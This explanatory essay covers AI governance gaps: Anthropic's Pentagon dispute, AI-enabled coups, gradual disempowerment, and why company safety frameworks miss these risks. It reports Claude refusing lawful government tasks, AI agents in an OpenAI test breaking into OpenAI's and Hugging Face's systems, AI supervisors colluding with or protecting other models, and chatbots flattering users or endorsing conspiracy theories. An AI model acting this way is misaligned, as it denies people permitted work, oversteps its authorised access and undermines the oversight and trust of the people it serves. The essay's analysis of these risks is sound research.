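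Claude's refusals are a much better check on Anthropic's customers than on Anthropic, whose insiders have further ways around a refusal. They could use a "helpful-only" version of the model, retrain it, or change the constitution. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic has not said who must approve changes to the document. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* calls it "an alignment tool rather than a binding statement" of Anthropic's beliefs, and not a source of legal liability. An essay in Lawfare argues that treating Claude as a good person obscures the fact that power lies with the corporation that builds, configures and sells it.

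### The dispute with the Pentagon

The most powerful of those customers, the US military, did not accept the check. Anthropic's terms for the military banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Both bans are relevant to a coup, because a ruler could use surveillance to find opponents and autonomous weapons to attack them. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to such a term, and Anthropic refused. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

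Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with different results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the company's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but could not order other agencies to drop Anthropic or forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

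In September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority wrote that the President and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". In October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the full court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

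The September ruling also gives some evidence that a model's restrictions can hold against a government. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The government still won the right to exclude Claude. A military has good reasons to want tools that work when it needs them, and nothing suggests that the refused tasks involved seizing power. But any model that reliably refuses illegal orders will probably also refuse some legal ones by mistake. Those mistakes would give even an honest government a reason to replace the model, and a dishonest government could use them as an excuse to do so.

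One company's refusal also achieves little if a government can get a similar model without the restriction from another supplier. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, while xAI and Mistral also seek defence work.

Even a company that keeps its restrictions may not know whether the customer obeys them. Journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use did not break Anthropic's rules because a person had made the final decision. Anthropic could hardly verify this without knowing how Claude was used.

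### Who would enforce the promise?

A company's promise to stop its models from helping with biological weapons mainly restrains its customers. A promise to prevent a coup would also have to restrain the company's own leaders, who can rewrite the promise. The other likely offenders are heads of government and military commanders. A term such as "any lawful use" offers little protection against a government that can change or reinterpret the law.

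Current laws mostly do not restrict governments. California's SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and it often does not cover harm from AI that follows its owner's instructions. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These exemptions are understandable, because California has no authority over the US army and EU countries have kept control of their own security. A company following the EU's Code of Practice could still identify a coup as a systemic risk, but a coup is not one of the four risks the Code requires it to identify.

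### Are existing laws against coups enough?

One can reply that no commitment is needed because coups are already illegal. Plotters risk prison, boards can dismiss chief executives, and courts can overrule governments, as Lin's ruling showed. This is reasonable as long as plotters need hundreds of helpers, any of whom might go to the police. It would be odd to ask an AI company to promise that its leaders will not commit treason when nobody asks this of arms manufacturers.

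Criminal law deters coups mainly by punishing the ones that fail, because whoever succeeds controls the prosecutors. Courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings, so if AI systems loyal to the ruler did those officials' work, the ruler could ignore a judge's ruling.

Corporate law has a similar weakness. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and agreed to reinstate him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The staff were defending their chief executive, but their threat worked because the company could not function without them. Staff who wanted to stop a chief executive from abusing a model would have much less influence if AI did most of their work.

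The law is also unclear about the early steps of a plot, which would be the easiest to stop. American economic espionage law clearly applies if an employee corrupts a model for a foreign government. In other cases prosecutors would probably use the main computer-crime statute, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested it against employees who misuse their legitimate access. An executive might have an even better defence by arguing that the company had authorised the change.

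Existing law would therefore work best if somebody discovered the plot early. The evidence would probably be in the company's training records and logs of internal use. Anthropic plans to have an outside expert review its report on its logs, but it does not promise to let the expert see the logs. An executive who could keep an incident out of the report could therefore also keep it from the expert.

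## Does any commitment address gradual disempowerment?

No company framework or law requires anyone to prevent gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over people's roles in them. Unlike a coup, it can happen without anyone planning it, even if the AI systems involved never disobey anyone. The EU's rules are broad enough to include it but let companies decide whether to consider it. Anthropic has done some of the most useful research on the subject but has not promised to act on its findings.

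### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build the argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work and thought.
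3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Drift in one system spreads to others. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for example, and then use the new law to become wealthier.
6. With enough drift, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may even struggle to survive.

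The most original part of the argument is about the influence people have without trying. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Someone who wants coffee can buy it because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages and the customer earns a wage too. If AI did the work, companies would have less reason to pay people, who would then have less money to spend on what they want.

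Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote and passed on most stories and ideas, a harmful ideology could spread without healthy human followers. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, a later essay, compares such ideas to a virus that has adapted to one species and occasionally infects another. The virus doesn't depend on the second species, so nothing limits the harm it does there.

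Competition drives gradual disempowerment. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may beat a rival whose staff check every decision, so the rival has to do the same or shrink. This can happen even when each AI system does what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual models follow their developers' intentions will not be enough to prevent it.

In a mild version of gradual disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose their say in how society is run. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is thriving but who have little influence over the states around them. In a severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

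*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress in 2026 shows no sign of stopping, but the scenarios also require institutions to give AI most of the roles that people now fill, which is a much bigger step than AI beating people in tests.

### A state that no longer needs its workers

Taxes show how the argument might work. Suppose a government raises €70 billion a year from workers, through taxes on their wages and spending, and €30 billion from company profits. Over 20 years, automation cuts wages and workers' spending by 60%, while profits quadruple. If tax rates stay the same, workers pay €28 billion and companies pay €120 billion. Government revenue has risen by almost 50%, but workers' share of it has fallen from 70% to 19%.

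Automated companies now provide 81% of the government's revenue, so ministers listen carefully when these companies ask for looser rules or threaten to leave. The government could also wait out a general strike, which would once have cut off most of its income. Schools used to pay for themselves partly through the taxes of the people they educated, but the finance ministry now gets a better return from power stations and data centres.

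The government could use its new wealth to pay everyone a basic income. This would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, in which the state fixes the problem in the economy but people become more vulnerable to problems in the state. Elections would continue, and every AI system might work as intended.

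The best evidence for this chain comes from "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments that tax their citizens less tend to be less accountable to them. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, applies the comparison to AI and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive. But its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Saudi Arabia and Oman provide for their citizens fairly generously while giving them little political power, which looks more like the mild version of disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

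The argument is weakest in its step from a state that needs people less to one that neglects them. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. Pensioners have an advantage that people in an automated economy would lack, since most working voters have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. Still, their example suggests that votes can protect people long after their work has lost its value.

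### Would owners, voters and leaders let it happen?

Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can lose their wages without losing their economic power. Somebody will still own the companies and data centres, and AI can invest the income on the owners' behalf. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax those wages. Because few people own much capital, Davidson expects wealth to become extremely concentrated. Power would then lie with a small group, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think humanity as a whole could lose it.

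Kulveit replied that ownership offers less protection than it seems to. Owners rely on the state to enforce their property rights, and this matters more once they can't fall back on a wage. Ownership can also become nominal. Britain still collects taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how the government uses the money. In an interview with Wiblin, his co-author Duvenaud gave the example of English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

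The royal example is not very convincing because, as one critic of Kulveit's reply pointed out, English kings lost much of their power through violence and the threat of it. Charles I was beheaded, and his son James II was overthrown. The aristocrats are a better precedent for a gradual loss, but they lost power to other people, which fits Davidson's prediction of a new elite.

Davidson also expects AI to warn people in time. If developers have learned to make AI honest and obedient, presidents and chief executives can ask it where their decisions will lead, and they will not want to lose control. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Steve Byrnes questions this with what he calls the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": people who lack wisdom will not get it from an AI that merely satisfies their preferences, because they may prefer to avoid hard questions. Developers could train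 AI to challenge its users, but they would have to want to, and users would have to choose that AI over a more flattering one.

Much of this disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen with AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes reasonably well. He agrees that it would not happen with AI that reliably served humanity's considered interests. The risk also depends on whom a government's AI serves. If it serves the institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer shape, and if it serves the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship.

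Other critics doubt that competition would be strong enough. Davidson notes that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders should be able to agree on limits. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), sees no reason to expect AI systems around the world to collude against people and thinks checks and balances are much more likely to last.

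Cowen's point about collusion works better against a coordinated AI takeover than against gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that AI systems cooperate. Rivalry between the systems could even increase the pressure to remove people. Davidson's point is more serious, because an agreement between a few leaders could relieve that pressure. But the leaders would have to agree on how to share the gains, and they would have to check that everyone was complying. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* suggests that AI could either defeat the methods people use to verify agreements or provide better ones.

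Estimates of the danger are personal judgements, and they differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Davidson guesses that a loss of power by all humans, despite well-aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, says its authors feel "very uncertain" about the likelihood. Davidson's estimate covers only a loss of power by all humans, so even if it is right, most people could still lose their influence without anyone staging a coup.

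### Can anyone measure it?

Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. This is reassuring only if somebody detects the process early enough. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) find that no widely accepted measures for detecting such a process exist. They propose measuring how many groups have members who can together settle a decision, how few members such a group needs, and how many of those members are human.

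People can lose influence over a board much faster than they lose seats on it. Suppose a board has five human members and decides by majority. Any three members can settle a question, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems replace two members, only one of those groups is still all human. If they replace a third, the two remaining people need an AI system's vote to decide anything, and the three AI systems can together outvote them on every question.

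Counting board seats would miss other losses of human control. Moon and Boudreaux warn that AI could choose which options reach an all-human board. People may also approve whatever AI recommends. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing for this by sending human supervisors decisions they should reject and seeing whether they do. It also cautions against treating AI use as a measure of disempowerment, since a programmer whose AI writes all the code may have more control over the result than before.

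Governments already measure the share of national income that goes to workers, and a lasting fall would be an important warning, but it could come late. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before AI can do every job.

The largest studies so far examine conversations with chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. About 0.076% of the conversations, or roughly 1,140, had a severe potential to distort beliefs. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with the same potential.

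Actual harm was harder to identify. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs, such as acting on a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed. In 0.018%, they found signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret at sending a message Claude wrote. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret taking advice never return to say so.

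The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% in software development. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the problem seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though that may be because different people were submitting ratings. Users rated the flagged conversations positively more often than average. This supports Byrnes's doubt that people will choose AI that challenges them, and it means that training models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

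A more reassuring study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. People led the work in 72% of them, and AI worked largely alone in 18.2%. Users were also more careful when more was at stake, using Claude's answer unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks but only 13% of those about the most serious ones. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because an AI labelled the conversations and the researchers checked each category by hand on only ten of them, adjusting their instructions until the AI's labels matched their own.

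Neither study is much evidence about society as a whole, because both cover one company's chatbot and count only conversations that involve a person. The society-wide argument is mainly about work that no longer involves people. Shao and colleagues excluded Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code, where Claude does much more of the work alone. A company could replace a whole department with agents and add no conversations to either sample.

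Sharma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, accept that the society-wide scenario is more permanent and structural than what they measured, but they suggest a link between the two. If people who rely heavily on AI outcompete those who don't, but produce work that reflects their own values less, more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people value. Testing this would require evidence about which workers and companies succeed, which conversations can't provide.

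Some of the paper's authors also collect warning signs from the news in their *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, which reports that Albania appointed an AI called Diella as a government minister. Diella runs on OpenAI's models and had previously helped citizens use online services. A ministerial title doesn't show that an AI has power, and a system that quietly drafts most of a ministry's decisions might matter far more.

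### How the scenario escapes the rules

The company frameworks do not name gradual disempowerment, and their sections on loss of control cover a different risk. OpenAI's definition concerns whether people can direct, modify or shut down a model. In the tax example, people can do all three, and the models would pass every test of obedience. But a company that switched off its AI would go bankrupt if its rivals kept theirs running.

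Claude's constitution does not solve the problem either. It tells Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately, but gradual disempowerment can happen through legal steps, such as replacing a team of accountants with AI or lobbying for lower taxes, so Claude would have no obvious moment at which to refuse.

The EU's rules come closest to covering the scenario. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on society as a whole, and examples under the Code of Practice include harm to democratic processes. A company could therefore present the tax example as one of the scenarios the Code requires. But it would be assessing its own model, which might contribute very little to a change involving thousands of companies. Every developer could truthfully report that its model added little to the risk, even if their models together transformed the economy. OpenAI's public document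 for regulators covers only the four compulsory risks, which do not include gradual disempowerment.

California's SB 53 excludes gradual disempowerment more clearly, because its wording requires a "single incident." The Dumfries House Principles come closest to addressing it among the joint pledges, but they are too vague to help.

Gradual disempowerment therefore only partly passes the first test of coverage, under the EU's broad wording, and fails the other three. Nobody has to assess it, and no commitment states what action a finding would trigger, so outsiders have no promised action to check.

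Companies do study related questions outside their frameworks. Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks which jobs and tasks people use Claude for. Anthropic staff also led the study by Sharma and colleagues, which reported unflattering results about Claude. The company's Societal Impacts team ran the analysis for a study by Shao and colleagues at Stanford. Without this work, the public would know much less about how people use AI.

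However, research is not a commitment, because Anthropic can stop a study, choose different questions or keep the results to itself. It also hasn't said how common disempowering conversations would have to become before it retrained a model or delayed a release. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because Anthropic controls the data. Even the Stanford researchers, who designed the questions and drew their own conclusions, received only grouped results.

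There is good reason not to expect AI companies to prevent gradual disempowerment alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen "downstream", in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. An AI company can't set taxes or guarantee anyone a pension, and few voters would want it to. But these limits don't explain why companies make no promises about the parts they control, such as how their models treat users who defer to them.

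### Should people ever hand over decisions?

Companies would find it hard to promise to prevent gradual disempowerment without agreeing on what is wrong with it. Davidson thinks refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. 80,000 Hours accepts that a society run by benevolent AI might look like a utopia, but worries that humanity could give up control unintentionally, in a way few people would endorse.

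AI leaders argued publicly about gradual disempowerment in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control".

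Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should never trade their self-determination, or the legitimacy of their institutions, for greater safety or efficiency (Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him (Constantin (2026), *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

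The dispute shows that people building these systems disagree about whether giving up control would be a disaster, at least if the AI were good enough. The views of some employees are not company policy, though, and Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. That distinction is sensible for a single decision, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that enough completed tasks can change who governs. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September, and Anthropic reached that point without having to decide that AI should run the company. Amodei's insistence on democratic processes doesn't fully answer this concern, because people in the tax example never lose the vote. Control could still shift this way if AI ministers were banned, and a ban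 on delegating tasks to AI would outlaw most of what these companies sell.

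## Why are these risks hard to govern?

By the end of 2025, researchers had described secret internal use, collusion, theft of weights, AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and OpenAI has published a new document for regulators, but most of the gaps in coverage remain. The gaps have five plausible explanations: strict criteria for choosing risks, rules that apply to one model or company at a time, secrecy, conflicts of interest, and competition. Each explains some of the gaps well, but several look more like neglect, because a company could close them on its own without much sacrifice.

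### Criteria that screen out slow harms

OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards for a risk only if it meets all five criteria in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI labels and defines them roughly as follows:

1. "Plausible": there is an identifiable path by which frontier AI would cause severe harm.
2. "Measurable": OpenAI can create or adopt tests of capabilities "that closely track the potential for the severe harm".
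3. "Severe": the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. "Net new": nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. "Instantaneous or irremediable": people would feel the harm immediately, or would have no feasible way to repair it.

Gradual disempowerment fails the second criterion because it depends on how thousands of employers and governments use AI, which model tests cannot track closely. It probably also fails the fifth until people can no longer reverse the harm, because before then the harm is neither immediate nor irreparable. OpenAI gave a similar reason for dropping persuasion in 2025, writing that many of the challenges need "solutions at a systemic or societal level".

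A bloodless coup might not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, injuries and financial losses, and such a coup might cause few of these at first. OpenAI could fix this by adding the loss of democratic government to the definition.

Strict criteria for which risks to cover can't fully explain these gaps, because Anthropic has looser criteria and similar gaps. It counts "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as a catastrophic risk, which could easily include a coup in a major power. It also doesn't require risks to be easy to measure, since it kept its threshold for automated research despite finding it "difficult to operationalize". Yet its policy has no category for coups or gradual disempowerment.

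They explain even less about collusion. OpenAI's framework lists "colluding with oversight models" as an example of undermining safeguards, which is one of the research categories that don't meet all five criteria. If OpenAI finds collusion in a model that is already "High" or "Critical" in a tracked category, it may require proof that its safeguards would still work. Researchers have since measured how often AI supervisors protect other models, so OpenAI has less reason to treat collusion only as a research subject.

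*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticises companies for leaving risks they don't yet understand out of their safety frameworks. Its main example is Anthropic's policy of March 2025, which left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand it well enough. The same policy required a compelling case that no threat model outside its assessments posed a substantial risk, which Anthropic could hardly make about a danger it said it didn't understand.

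Collman and colleagues contrast this with the petroleum industry, where companies document known risks and either plan how to reduce each one or have managers formally accept it. After accidents and near misses, investigators look for risks the company had not expected and add them to the list. Someone is therefore responsible even for poorly understood risks.

### Harms that arise between companies

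Even with broader criteria, a company's framework would cover only its own models. When pricing agents from four developers keep prices high, or thousands of businesses replace their staff with AI, no single developer's assessment captures the whole effect.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research centre GovAI, explains how small risks can add up. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, adding a second such model roughly doubles the risk, and could more than double it if the models escaped and exchanged code or strategies. Companies might also fail to notice a gradual increase. If ten companies in turn each raised the total risk by 5%, it would rise by about 63% overall (1.05^10 − 1).

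Financial regulators have faced a similar problem. In the 2008 crisis, banks sold assets to protect themselves, which pushed down prices and weakened other banks that held the same assets. Inspectors who examined one bank at a time could easily miss this danger, because selling could be prudent for each bank even when it was disastrous for the banks as a group.

Bank regulators now also look at the whole financial system. The Federal Reserve tests the largest American banks against the same hypothetical recession. Under the international Basel III rules, banks whose failure would most damage others must hold extra capital, and national regulators can demand more from all banks when lending grows too fast. These requirements still apply to individual banks, but regulators set them using information from many banks. Governments can therefore regulate a harm that no single company causes.

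The comparison with banking rules works well for collusion between agents from different developers, because a regulator could collect prices and transcripts from all the developers. It works less well for gradual disempowerment. Bank regulators can measure losses in money and have many past failures to study, but there is no accepted measure of human influence over society. Bank regulators also adopted many of these rules only after the 2008 crisis, and people might not recover from a severe loss of influence in time to learn from it.

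This explanation does not fully account for the Hugging Face attack. All the agents ran on OpenAI's models, inside OpenAI's test environment, so OpenAI could have tested how they behaved in groups without another company's help. Its framework already applied to "any agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier, wording broad enough to include a group of agents.

### What only the company can see

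Outsiders usually can't tell which models a company uses internally, how well it protects the models' weights, or what its monitors miss. This secrecy is a good explanation for weak rules on internal use and weight theft.

Companies also have reasons not to investigate their own risks too closely. Collman and colleagues argue that an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and make politicians question whether to let frontier developers operate at all. This is their suspicion about companies' motives, and they expect an honest estimate to be alarming because they think building superintelligent AI with today's knowledge would most likely end in disaster.

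A company that both judges the danger and pays for the response will find it hard to be strict about both. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic said this created an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed, and gave that as one reason for rewriting the policy in 2026. Anthropic can now conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is high without automatically having to stop anything. It therefore has less reason to understate the risk, but the report is also less useful as a safeguard.

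Banks also know much more about their loans than the public does, but government examiners can read their internal records. This access doesn't guarantee that regulators will act on what they find. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had found serious problems there, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Similarly, OpenAI's staff had a correct explanation of an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in but let the test continue.

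Tax offices and statistical agencies already hold much of the evidence relevant to gradual disempowerment, such as the share of national income that goes to workers, so company secrecy does little to explain inaction on this risk. The agencies struggle to decide what to measure and how to respond.

### When the company may be the threat

A promise not to misuse AI is weakest when the people who made it are the ones most able to break it. This applies most clearly to coups, but also to executives who might secretly use a powerful internal model for their own ends. It doesn't apply to most thefts of model weights, because the company is the victim and wants to prevent them.

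Companies limit their leaders' control over their safety frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust must also approve any outside reviewers. At OpenAI, executives can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI also acknowledges in its framework that safeguards for "Critical" models must withstand malicious people inside the company, but it doesn't explain how they would withstand the chief executive.

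Accounting law shows that a conflict of interest doesn't have to prevent regulation. Executives are in the best position to falsify a company's accounts, so the United States tightened the rules on them in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Chief executives of listed companies must personally certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Outside auditors answer to a committee of independent directors, not to management. Some executives still commit fraud, but they can't legally skip an outside audit.

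Governments could impose rules like those for accounting on an AI company whose leaders might misuse its models. That comparison fails when the government itself is the threat, since a president planning a coup would not enforce rules against it. Of the five explanations for why these risks are hard to govern, the conflict of interest best fits that kind of coup.

### How competition discourages safeguards

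Suppose two developers are deciding whether to adopt a safeguard. A developer that adopts it gives up 3 units, and each developer gains 2, because a disaster would harm both. If both adopt it, each gains 2 units from its own safeguard and 2 from the other's. The table shows the result for one developer.

| | The other developer adopts | The other developer doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt | 2 + 2 − 3 = +1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
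| Don't adopt | +2 | 0 |

Each developer gets 1 unit more by not adopting, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 0, although each would have had +1 if both had adopted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 1 unit for not adopting would reverse the incentive. For example, a penalty of 1.5 would leave a developer that doesn't adopt with +0.5 instead of +1 if the other adopts, and −1.5 instead of −1 if the other doesn't.

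The result depends on who benefits from the safeguard. If it saved the developer 4 units, adopting it would be worthwhile even if no competitor did the same, since 4 − 3 = +1. Competition should therefore discourage safeguards most when the harm falls mainly on other people, as it would if criminals stole a model and used it to make a weapon.

A deal also depends on the developers agreeing about the danger. A developer that thought each safeguard would save it only 1 unit would expect 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 if both adopted, so it would refuse even a fair deal. The penalty would then have to exceed 2 units. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, doubts for a similar reason that today's AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by one developer as an opportunity rather than a warning.

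Banks faced a similar competitive problem in the 1980s. American regulators worried that stricter capital rules would put their banks at a disadvantage, particularly against Japanese ones. This competition made it harder for one country to act alone, but it also gave countries a reason to agree. The 1988 Basel Accord set a common minimum for international banks.

### What the competitor clauses allow

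According to Williams and colleagues, by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models, though some did so only implicitly. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The clauses that let developers loosen their safety commitments became broader over time. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting the government. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that its recommended security levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them.

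Williams and colleagues point out that a rival's unprotected model may leave little benefit in protecting yours against terrorists only if the terrorists know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. This argument against safeguards is weaker still for accidents, because each additional unsafe model puts more people at risk. They add that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

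A company would also need to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Companies struggle to judge this even for their own models. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the facts about its rival before using its clause. That would be hard to do honestly, so the clause is less permissive than it first appears, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met this requirement.

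Under its current policy, Anthropic mostly promises to match safer rivals. Besides the two narrow cases in which it must delay, it promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if doing so would be no more burdensome than it was for the competitor. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy doesn't cover the most likely case, in which Anthropic has a strong rival with worse safeguards.

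Developers can solve the dilemma in the table by promising to match each other. If each adopts whenever the other does, and each can check that the other has, both can reach +1. But if each waits for the other to go first, both can keep their promises without adopting anything.

Anthropic has a further rule for going ahead when it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals, its Risk Report must compare their models and safeguards with its own, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report. These requirements at least make it hard for a chief executive to use rivals as a justification without others knowing.

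### Is the case against pausing alone an excuse?

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge mainly because a developer that paused alone would let the rivals with the weakest protections set the pace. That developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that in today's political climate, pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and would probably help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

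Mowshowitz calls this an "excuse". He objects that Anthropic's policy now requires it to hold back an unsafe model only in narrow cases, and that Anthropic judges its own arguments for safety. He also worries that the company will not stay able to pause. Collman and colleagues had raised a similar concern about an earlier revision. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, but it had dropped that promise by March 2025. A company that doesn't prepare for a pause makes pausing more expensive, and can then cite the expense as a reason not to pause.

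Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones, though he accepts that people could easily get the impression that the commitments were binding. Williams and Freund agree that acting alone is a real problem. But they think Anthropic could still have made some unconditional promises with little sacrifice and without letting a careless rival take the lead, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability.

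Anthropic's argument is persuasive against a long pause while it has close competitors, but much less so against shorter delays. Even in July 2026, Anthropic wrote in its policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the company had dropped its pledge because of a problem it expected to have.

Events since then also show that a developer can slow down alone. In August OpenAI paused some work over Astra's hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*), and in November Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models. Neither case is much evidence about a pause of a year or more. OpenAI also had an unusually strong private reason to act, since its agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's.

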